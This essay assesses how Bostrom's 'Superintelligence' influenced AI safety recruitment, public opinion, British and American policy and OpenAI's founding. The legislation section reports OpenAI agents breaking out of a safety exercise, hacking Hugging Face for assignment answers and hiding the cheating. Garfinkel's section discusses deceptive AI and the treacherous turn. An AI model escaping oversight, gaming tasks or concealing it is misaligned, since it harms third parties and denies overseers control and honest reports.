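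Respondents credited organisations with 60 to 70 per cent of the 34 influences' total impact, books, blog posts and other content with 20 to 30 per cent, and groups and discussion platforms with 10 to 20 per cent. Rose names seven influences that scored highly on several measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, FHI, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Bostrom's writing therefore scored about as well as whole organisations. But no single influence received more than 10 per cent of the points, and the share for all written content fell to about 15 per cent on the one measure that also counted conversations with particular people.

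These figures probably overstate the book's influence. They combine it with everything else Bostrom wrote, including the papers on existential risk he had been publishing since 2002. Rose thinks most of the recorded effects happened between 2015 and 2018, just after the book came out, when it was likely to be most influential. The survey also consists mainly of success stories, so it misses readers the book put off. The order of the questions affected the answers too. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation or work among their top influences without prompting, then ranked a different one above it once they saw the list.

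The survey also asked the most important question here, whether something else would have had a similar effect, but the published summary doesn't tally the answers. Open Philanthropy also withheld some of its results, partly to avoid publicly ranking organisations. The published results therefore show how much credit respondents gave the book, but not how much would have changed without it.

About 4 per cent of respondents first met these ideas in a class at school or university, and fewer first met them through Bostrom's work. The most common introduction was through a friend, partner or relative. Bostrom ranked among the strongest influences on respondents, but most of them had already heard of the subject from someone else. A few more first met the ideas through the blog Wait But Why, whose long post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom, so the book's indirect reach was somewhat wider.

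### The follow-up survey of 2023

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving reports a second survey, from 2023. In it, 329 people were asked to name the four influences that had mattered most to their careers, with no list to choose from.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
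| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |

Three times as many people named Yudkowsky as named Bostrom, and Yudkowsky had been writing about AI for years before *Superintelligence* appeared. Only 12 people named Bostrom, so allowing for chance alone, his share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6 per cent. The sample may also be skewed, because some respondents' names came from organisations that recruit and train people for the field, and respondents knew that a funder of such programmes was asking. The survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when the book was six to eight years old. It can't show that Bostrom's influence had declined since the first survey, because the earlier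 results divided up credit, while these count the people who named him.

Newcomers now often enter the field through fellowships rather than the book. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes these periods of training and research for beginners as apparently the default way in. The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that a workshop can change people's careers without being exceptionally good, but a piece of writing usually can't. A successful book is therefore harder to replace than a successful workshop.

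### Persuasion, respectability and a book to hand on

The surveys can't show how the book affected its readers. It could have persuaded newcomers, made the subject respectable for people with reputations to protect, or given people who were already convinced something to share with friends. Without the book, each of these effects would have come from a different source.

Ben Garfinkel is the clearest case of a newcomer whom the book persuaded. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he recalls that he became interested in the area by reading *Superintelligence*, mainly because he found its argument about a single system causing havoc convincing. He went on to study AI governance at FHI. He says many people he knows became interested through the book, Yudkowsky's essays or writing derived from them. His account is credible because he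 had rejected much of the book's argument by then and had little reason to exaggerate its importance. But Yudkowsky's essays would still have been online without the book, so some of these people might have become interested anyway.

Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He studied computer science and cognitive science, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. A grant in 2022 let him start research on the side. The following year he joined MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, and then founded Apollo Research to test AI systems for deception. When the grantmaker at Coefficient Giving asked what had mattered most, Hobbhahn named people who already took AI safety seriously, the grants, MATS and the donors who funded Apollo's start, but not the book. The book may have started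 him on this path, but whoever gave it to him might have found another way to interest him.

*The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, now also brings people into the field. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy when he arrived at Harvard. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, turned from nuclear winter to AI after reading it. Between 2014 and 2020, people convinced of the risk had fewer such books to give away, so *Superintelligence* was harder to replace. *The Precipice* is not an independent replacement, because Ord was Bostrom's colleague at FHI.

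Arguments alone did little to bring Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, into the field. At 14 he read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which led him to Yudkowsky's circle and to effective altruism. Years later he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". A careers call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people who did the work, and a year of internships made it seem like a real profession to him. The book plays no part in his account. The grantmaker picked these stories, choosing people who had started relevant work within the past five years, so the stories provide little evidence about the years when *Superintelligence* was new.

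The effect on respectability is harder to find in recruitment surveys, because a professor who felt freer to discuss AI risk in 2015 may never have thought of this as entering a field. The literature offers some evidence. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström writes about AI risk, and in Häggström (2021) he treats *Superintelligence* as a book-length elaboration of an argument that Yudkowsky had made less explicitly in 2008. He notes that the argument has since appeared in many other works, including several of his own. Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents will seek power, and Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. This is normal academic work on a claim close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, but that thesis was in print by 2012, so the book doesn't account for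 all the later academic work on it.

The best evidence about staff at AI companies comes from Karnofsky, whose friends in machine learning told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. That suggests the book started conversations inside the profession, but it doesn't show how many people changed jobs as a result. Nanda's experience suggests that a visible career path mattered more to someone choosing a career.

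### Garfinkel's objection: too little scrutiny

Garfinkel came to think that people were changing careers because of an argument that hardly anyone had checked. He objected that the fullest published case for existential accidents, which came from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, had serious gaps, though he did not deny that AI could be dangerous.

Much of Garfinkel's criticism concerns speed. The classic scenarios imagine one system leaping far beyond all earlier ones. If abilities grow gradually and many systems share them, people should see small failures before large ones. This matters most for the treacherous turn, which can succeed only if nobody notices the deception in time. Garfinkel points out that a robotic gripper had already learned to look as if it was holding an object when it wasn't. With millions of systems in use, some would try to deceive people and get caught long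 before any could destroy the world. He concedes that this argument is less reassuring the more sudden progress is.

He also disputes an inference drawn from instrumental convergence, that because most possible goals would be dangerous in a powerful system, the systems people build will probably have dangerous goals. Garfinkel compares this to reasoning about an aircraft with ten windows that can each be open or shut. At least one window is open in 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, but nobody expects to fly in such an aircraft, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Similarly, the danger from AI depends on whether training tends to produce safe goals, and counting the possible goals can't show whether it does. A defender of Bostrom can reply that engineers know how to shut a window but do not yet know how to give a system the right goal. Garfinkel answers that machine learning already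 produces subtle behaviour that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces, so it might learn human preferences too.

He compares the result to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem may still be true, but the proof does not establish it. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident fell roughly tenfold. He would still encourage a machine learning researcher who cares about the long-term future to work on alignment. But he was uncomfortable urging someone drawn to biosecurity to switch to AI when the case rested partly on "one book that a lot of people have sort of moved away from".

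Good critics, including Hanson and Grace, had surprisingly little effect. Garfinkel suggests that doubtful readers assumed that someone more expert had already dealt with their worry, perhaps in a private document. Many of the book's readers seem to have made this assumption, and wide acceptance of the argument then looked like proof that others had examined it. In 2012 Karnofsky had made the opposite mistake, assuming that silent experts had good objections.

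If Garfinkel is right, the book achieved less than the number of recruits suggests. When AI safety recruits someone who would otherwise have worked on preventing pandemics, biosecurity loses a researcher. The net effect could be negative if that person was much better suited to biology.

### The reply: research had moved on

Some readers disputed Garfinkel's history when he answered their questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. One participant recalled that by the summer of 2017, staff at leading organisations were already saying that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model" of AI risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described the subject in terms of ordinary machine learning in 2016, and Paul Christiano, who expected fairly gradual progress but still thought AI dangerous, had also published work by then. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, said that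 his memory matched Garfinkel's more closely, but he suspected that he, Christiano and others had chosen to work with machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach.

The reply works better as a defense of the research than as an account of why people joined the field. People who joined because of a story about one system's sudden leap could still do useful work on problems that didn't depend on it. But arguments developed in 2017 can't explain why someone changed careers in 2015. The older case also persisted. As late as August 2022, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) listed holes in a version of the argument that Grace had pieced together from reading and many conversations with people in the field. Her list was the kind of scrutiny Garfinkel had wanted, though it came eight years after the book.

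Hobbhahn's career suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Garfinkel expected weak forms of deception to appear before catastrophic ones, but someone has to test for them. Hobbhahn founded Apollo because he thought nobody was doing so. Someone alarmed by the book's picture could therefore do the work that would make a more gradual future safer.

Garfinkel thinks "something went wrong, epistemically", but he allows that the field may have set roughly the right priorities anyway, because so few people worked on AI safety in 2017. In a late addition to the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he guessed that the film *The Boss Baby* had cost more to make and market than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance. He thought the subject deserved at least five times the film's cost. His objection therefore counts heavily against the reasoning of the book's readers, but much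 less against their conclusions.

### The workforce today, and the book's share of it

80,000 Hours counted more than a thousand people working full-time on AI safety by 2025. It also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from one provider, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time jobs in the field. Unless BlueDot trained almost the entire field, the workforce is now well above a thousand or the two counts define a job in AI safety differently. Two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 researchers in 2026, along with about 300 people for other roles, though not all of them will stay in the field. 80,000 Hours attributes the growth partly to the surge of interest in large language models and partly to deliberate recruitment, which it does itself. Donors paid for most of the recruitment programmes, so the book's influence on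 donors helped bring in people who never read it.

As a rough estimate of the book's direct effect, take a workforce of 1,000 people. If 12 in every 329 count Bostrom's writing among their main influences, that is about 36 people. If half of those mean *Superintelligence*, and a quarter of that half would never have joined without it, the book accounts for four or five careers. On more generous assumptions, 6 per cent of the workforce count his writing among their main influences, three quarters of them mean the book, and three quarters of those would never have joined without it. The book then accounts for about 34 careers.

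The book's share was probably larger in the early years, when there were fewer ways into the field. Suppose it influenced ten of the few dozen people working in the field in 2017. If seven of them would otherwise have arrived a year later, the book added seven years of work. If the other three would never have come, and each stayed for nine years, it added another 27. Those three people account for almost four fifths of the total, so the estimate depends mainly on how many recruits would never have entered the field without the book.

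## Public and political concern

The book may have influenced a few donors and recruits, but its argument reached far more people. If it made voters and politicians worry, it could have affected AI development without bringing anyone into the field. The University of Oxford makes this claim most fully in *AI*, a case study it submitted to the UK's 2021 research assessment. Panels graded such studies on how much research had changed the world outside universities. Because the grades affected each university's share of public money, Oxford had good reason to claim as much as it could.

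### Oxford's figures

Oxford reported that the book had sold over 250,000 copies, appeared in 31 languages and reached more than 7 million people. The sales figure is credible, because Oxford University Press is a department of the university. The 7 million figure adds together two view counts given in the same document for Bostrom's 2015 TED talk, 4.8 million on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some people may have watched more than once, and some will have stopped early.

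View counts don't show whether a talk persuaded people either. Finding that out requires questioning them before and after it, as researchers did at a Harvard event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Oxford instead reported that dozens of people had said publicly that the book changed how they saw the risk, including one who now wanted to switch fields and work on the control problem. They were probably sincere, but dozens is a small number next to 250,000 buyers, and readers who were unmoved had less reason to post about the book.

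Even under generous assumptions, the direct effect on national opinion would be small. The United States has roughly 250 million adults. If every sale of the book and every view of the talk had come from a different American adult, a poll of 1,000 adults would include about one buyer and 28 viewers. If the talk had made a quarter of those viewers newly worried, the poll result would move by 0.7 percentage points, well inside the margin of error. The actual effect would be smaller still, because the buyers and viewers lived all over the world. The book could have shifted mass opinion only through people who repeated its argument to much larger audiences.

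Oxford's political evidence is weaker still. In March 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI testified to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which then recommended a standing commission on AI to set principles and advise on any limits to the technology's progress. That comes fairly close to Bostrom's concerns. Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, and it recommended more money for PhD places in AI and machine learning. That recommendation doesn't respond to the argument of *Superintelligence* and, if anything, more PhD students speed up the work that Bostrom wanted control research to outpace. The Lords also wanted grant applicants to show that they understood how people might misuse their research, but the book is mainly about machines that their makers can't control.

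In the last example, an informal all-party group of parliamentarians quoted the political scientist Allan Dafoe and recommended that Britain look at AI policy both nationally and internationally. According to Oxford's staff list, Dafoe started work there in September 2018, almost a year after the group's report. FHI would have existed without the book, so most of this testimony could have happened anyway, although the book's fame may explain why the Lords wanted to hear from Bostrom in person.

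### Endorsements and retellings

Elon Musk recommended the book in a tweet in August 2014. In March 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates joined Musk in a public discussion at the Boao Forum in China. Gates took the risk as seriously as Musk did and said he would "highly recommend" the book, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence*, a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He also called FLI's new research programme "absolutely fantastic", as Tegmark (2015) reported in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*.

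Gates's worries were already news by then. According to Emerj, a research firm, a brief remark he made about AI in an online question session on 28 January had drawn a flurry of attention. The book had been out for six months, so it may have caused those worries, or he may have recommended it because it matched worries he already had. Still, when he recommended the book again at the Code Conference, he called AI the most exciting thing going on, as Quartz reported in *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*.

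Tim Urban did more to explain the argument, in two long essays on the blog Wait But Why. The first, *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), was published on 22 January and had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second appeared, according to a post of the same name on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post's writer guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had seen the essay, and expected the pair to be the standard popular introduction for years, with Bostrom's book as the longer companion. Urban wrote at that length because his research had affected him so much, according to *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, a blog post recommending the essays. Without Bostrom's book, he could still have drawn on Yudkowsky's essays or on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he would have had no recent, careful treatment of what might go wrong.

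Journalists also reported the rebuttals. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom noted that many prominent researchers thought his basic views implausible, or a distraction from nearer problems. One of them, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". People who read about the argument in the press in 2015 therefore often also learned that experts disagreed with it.

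### The book's mark on the news

If this attention changed how people talked about AI, the change should appear in newspapers. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched thirty years of the *New York Times*, more than 3 million articles, for paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They found over 8,000, and three paid workers labelled each one for particular hopes and fears. Coverage of AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, almost five years before the book. Fear of losing control of AI also grew, to more than three times its share of AI articles in the 1980s. A smaller check of Reddit comments found a similar trend between 2010 and 2015.

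Bostrom may have contributed to the last part of that rise. "Doomsday" is among the keywords that the newspaper attached unusually often to AI stories between 2010 and 2015. But one of the paper's examples of an article about loss of control is from 2009 and is about scientists debating limits on research. Another, from 2015, names Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking as the people who were worried. There were only 231 mentions of losing control in the whole thirty years, fewer than eight a year, which is too few to distinguish an effect of the book's publication in July 2014 from chance.

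In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database for a narrower combination, AI and "existential risk". British papers first used the two together in 2007, in an article about a television series on which Bostrom was a guest. The phrase became familiar in 2012, when Cambridge set up its centre on the subject. On 1 May 2014, two months before the book came out, Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Across all English-language news, interest did not rise noticeably until about 2017, and it surged in 2023. The three-year delay suggests that the book did not have a large effect, and Nerlich thinks advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern about algorithms are likelier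 causes. Bostrom coined the phrase in 2002, so journalists could have taken it from his earlier work.

News coverage of AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted articles about AI on a group of large news sites and found that the monthly average rose from 132 in the six months before the release to 842 after it. Most of the extra coverage probably had little to do with superintelligence, Bostrom's subject. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in the Swedish press, articles about short-term risks increased most from January 2023, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. It also found that most articles made no central argument about risk.

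Even if search data showed a jump in 2014, nobody could safely credit it to *Superintelligence*, because the causes of such spikes are hard to identify. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025 and dropped back on 2 August. Participants in an online discussion, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike*, struggled to explain the rise, though they follow the subject closely. One suggested a European Commission consultation, but its dates did not quite fit.

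### Opinion polls before and after

Pollsters did not ask Americans about existential risk from AI until after the book came out, so nobody can compare opinion just before and just after it. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists 45 high-quality surveys, and the earliest is the Monmouth University Poll of April 2015, nine months after publication. It found that 44 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The poll also repeated a 1987 question about whether AI would do more harm or more good. The share expecting more harm had risen only from 39 to 42 per cent, but the share expecting more good had fallen from 20 to 11 per cent.

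The details of the 2015 poll don't suggest that the book drove public worry. A long book from an academic press presumably sold best among graduates who follow technology news. But only 28 per cent of graduates were worried about extinction, compared with 54 per cent of those with no education beyond high school. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard nothing, at 44 and 47 per cent. Graduates may have been even less worried a year earlier, but much of the public seems to have feared intelligent machines independently of Bostrom's book.

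Britain provides a cleaner comparison. Since 2016 YouGov has asked people there to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. That year 5 per cent chose robots or AI. In February 2022 the figure was still only 7 per cent, although the book and the talk had been available throughout those six years. By May 2023 it had risen to 17 per cent. Between those last two polls, ChatGPT was released and experts issued a series of warnings.

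American surveys show a similar jump, and then a second one. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the subject, asked people to name three possible causes of extinction without giving them a list. In December 2022, more than eight years after the book, 7 per cent mentioned AI. Four months later 12 per cent did, a rise the group tentatively attributed to coverage of ChatGPT. In its latest survey, in 2026, the figure was 34 per cent.

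That last figure is doubtful. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave Americans a list in August 2025, and only 16 per cent chose AI, though a list should make it easier to think of. Four months later, 24 per cent of the Observatory's respondents named it unprompted. The Observatory recruits about 300 people at a time through an online platform, and they may follow technology more closely than most Americans, so its trend is more useful than its levels.

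The table compares these figures with others from polls that repeat the same question. These include the Monmouth University Poll (2023), two YouGov polls of Americans (April 2023 and 2025), and two series about AI in general, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Gallup (2026).

| Question | Results | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Britons: AI among likely causes of extinction, from a list | 5% (2016), 7% (Feb 2022), 17% (15 months later) | YouGov |
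| Americans: AI named as a possible cause of extinction, no list | 7% (Dec 2022), 12% (Apr 2023), 15% (Apr 2024), 24% (Dec 2025), 34% (2026) | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Americans: worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% (Apr 2015), 55% (Jan 2023) | Monmouth University Poll |
| Americans: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (Apr 2023), 37% (Mar 2025), 43% (June 2025) | YouGov |
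| Americans: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 52% (2026) | Pew Research Center |
| Americans: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | Gallup |

Pew's measure of general unease about AI jumped in 2023 and has been roughly level since. But the share of people who connect AI with extinction has kept rising. The Observatory attributes this increase to faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily reported incidents in which AI systems escaped control.

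A single news item can also change people's answers, at least briefly. In April 2023 the Observatory showed each group of 50 Americans one article or video about the danger. Depending on the item, about 30 to 52 per cent of the group then ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. Bostrom's talk may well have had a similar effect on its viewers, but the British figures for 2016 and 2022 show little sign that it lasted or spread. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns built on extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives.

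### Ian Hogarth and the British government

A book that hardly shows up in polls can still matter politically if a few influential people read it. Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur and investor, finished *Superintelligence* on a flight to the United States and posted a summary for friends. In *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, he found the argument for an intelligence explosion convincing and recommended the book. He was struck by a method in which machines with safe values build a slightly cleverer machine and test its values before anyone goes further. He wrote that Bostrom's "terrifying point" was that the winner of an arms race is unlikely to have been so careful.

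In April 2023 Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* about the race to build "God-like AI". That June the government appointed him to chair its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November.

The undated notes show that Hogarth had read the book closely and that its point about racing had alarmed him, years before racing became his public theme. But he may have thought the same without it. He already knew something about machine learning, connected Bostrom's ideas with other writers' warnings about concentrated power, and mentioned no change of plans. His case also stands out only because of the job he later got, since thousands of other people finished the book, found it stimulating and carried on as before.

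Britain would very probably have created the taskforce without him, under someone else. The government set it up a few months after ChatGPT appeared, while an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was warning that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. At most, the book helped determine who ran the taskforce and what that person feared, which could still matter a good deal in a new institution.

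### The word in American law

Legislators now use the term "superintelligence" too. In March 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. A draft from his Senate office (2026) cites a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to impose such a prohibition, with prison sentences of up to twenty years.

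The bill uses the word "superintelligence" more broadly than Bostrom, who meant ability far beyond the human level. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, a system qualifies if it can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The performance test would cover machines that Bostrom called merely human-level, and his argument depends on the gap between those and superintelligence. The disempowerment test is closer to the book, as is the sponsors' concern about systems that subvert commands to shut down.

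The sponsors cite recent events as their reasons for the ban and don't mention Bostrom. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, they point to admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies. In the best-known case, over a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The sponsors also accuse the companies of breaking promises to stop if their systems became unsafe.

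Less radical politicians changed their positions for similar reasons. In May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* cited a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration had dropped its hands-off position because Anthropic's Claude Mythos could speed up complex cyberattacks.

The Observatory's surveys give a rough upper limit on the book's direct share of today's concern. Even if the book were responsible for all of the 7 per cent who named AI in December 2022, which is far too generous, that would be about a fifth of the 34 per cent who name it now. The rest of the increase came after ChatGPT. The word "superintelligence" in the bill's title is weak evidence for a larger share, because Bostrom had used it in print since the 1990s and Sanders and Casar could have banned the same systems under another name.

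The limit does not account for any help the book gave people in interpreting later events. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses the extinction argument as an ideological distraction, yet it traces two prominent warnings from that year to a chain of reasoning formulated by I. J. Good and Bostrom. An agent that cheats on an assignment and hides the cheating could be mistaken for an embarrassing software fault. Legislators who had heard for years that a machine might behave this way on its way to escaping control were more likely to see a reason for a ban. Bostrom was one of the people who had taught that interpretation to the experts they listened to.

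## The book's part in the founding of OpenAI

Few readers of *Superintelligence* had as much power to act on it as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Both recommended it in public, and in December 2015 they founded OpenAI with the engineer Greg Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. AGI is a system that can match or exceed people across a very wide range of tasks. If OpenAI would never have existed without the book, its founding is probably the largest change Bostrom caused in AI development.

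But praise is weak evidence of influence, so the dates matter more. Musk was clearly worried about AI before the book came out in July 2014. There is much less evidence that Altman was, and he was the one who proposed the laboratory.

### Musk's alarm before July 2014

In *The control key*, an article for TIME, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson traces Musk's alarm about AI to 2012, when Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, whom Musk had met at a conference, visited his rocket factory. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

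In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Hassabis makes a sharper point, that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars. In either version, the conversation took place two years before the book, so the book can't have been the source of Musk's worry. Bostrom still could have been, since he thanks both Hassabis and Musk in the acknowledgements. Hassabis may have been passing on something he had discussed with Bostrom, or he may have worked it out for himself, since he was trying to build such machines.

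DeepMind also had older links to the people who warned about AI. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, an investor who was then a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel's firm became one of DeepMind's first backers. So people worried about superintelligence had helped an ambitious AI developer raise money four years before Bostrom's book.

After talking to Hassabis, Musk began to warn Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, about the danger. They had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. Page was dismissive. Isaacson describes an argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, where Musk said that without safeguards AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page replied that machines surpassing people would be the next stage of evolution, and that consciousness in a machine would be just as valuable as in a human. He accused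 Musk of being biased in favour of his own species. At the end of that year Musk heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind, and he and his friend Luke Nosek, an investor, tried and failed to stop it.

Musk has since given a different date for the quarrel. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that his fears crystallised in a meeting with Page in 2015. Musk had read *Superintelligence* by then, so if that date is right, the book could have shaped what he said to Page. The two men may well have had the same argument more than once. Musk's attempt to stop Google from buying DeepMind is better evidence than either date, because he was acting on his fear of Google about half a year before the book went on sale.

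In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, and he brought up the *Terminator* films. At the start of August he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter, urged great care with AI and called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 3 August, as Arena Magazine reports, he tweeted that he hoped people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system), but added that it looked increasingly probable that they were.

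Musk sounded more alarmed in August than in June, and he used Bostrom's word. The book may have strengthened his fear or only given him a better way to express it. Five months later he announced his $10 million gift for other people's safety research, and nothing in the public record shows that he was planning a laboratory of his own at that point.

### Altman's blog post

Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that gives start-ups money and advice. His friend Thiel had talked with him about DeepMind, which could explain how Altman came to see Google's new subsidiary as the project to beat. But neither man has published notes of those talks, and the talks may have been more about business than danger.

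In February 2015, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In an aside, he called *Superintelligence* excellent and the best thing he had seen on the topic.

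Much of the post closely follows the book's argument. Altman restated the idea behind instrumental convergence, that a machine could wipe people out without being evil, and compared this to people washing their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He also took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, though he said the change might be too gradual to notice.

In other parts of the post, Altman drew on his own experience. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often achieve the goal they are given in ways nobody predicted. His undergraduate adviser had been excited by brain research suggesting that a single algorithm might underlie all intelligence, and Altman concluded that human-level AI could be one discovery away.

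He had first planned to write only about what to do, and added the case for worrying after showing drafts to a few people. So by early 2015 he took the danger for granted. He could have believed in it for years, or the book could have convinced him the previous summer, which would have left him enough time to get used to the idea.

Altman later gave much of the credit to Yudkowsky rather than Bostrom. In a February 2023 tweet, he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The tweet was partly a tease, since Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI is a disaster, and it came more than seven years after the founding. Still, it is a rare statement by a founder about which thinker mattered.

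### The emails of 2015

The plan for OpenAI first appears in an email that Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015, three months after the blog post. The lawsuit between the two men later made the email public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

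The book could have supplied part of this reasoning, both the danger and the idea that nobody can hold a technology back for ever. But neither claim is a reason to build the technology oneself. Someone who accepted both could instead have funded safety research, as Musk had done in January, or asked governments to step in. Altman's worry became a plan for a laboratory because DeepMind's progress and Google's decision to buy it raised the prospect of Google getting there first.

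Musk's cool reply also suggests that the initiative came from Altman, since Musk might have shown more enthusiasm if he had been looking for a way to found a rival. The book's effect on Altman therefore matters more than its effect on Musk, even though Musk's tweet is the more famous endorsement.

A month later Altman sent a fuller proposal. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he said seemed the safest version of the future, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. Five governors would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered "Agree on all", but neither Gates nor Moskovitz became a governor. Gates had recommended *Superintelligence* in public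 that spring, and Moskovitz's foundation was preparing its first grants for AI safety. Altman was therefore turning to rich people who had already shown some interest in the risk, and the book may have made it easier for them to say yes.

The later messages deal mainly with money, control and recruitment. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes an October exchange in which Altman suggested that Musk commit $100 million and proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. In November Musk wanted to name the laboratory Freemind, in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He wrote that he would give it time his other companies needed because, if he really believed that AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".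 He also told Brockman that month to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

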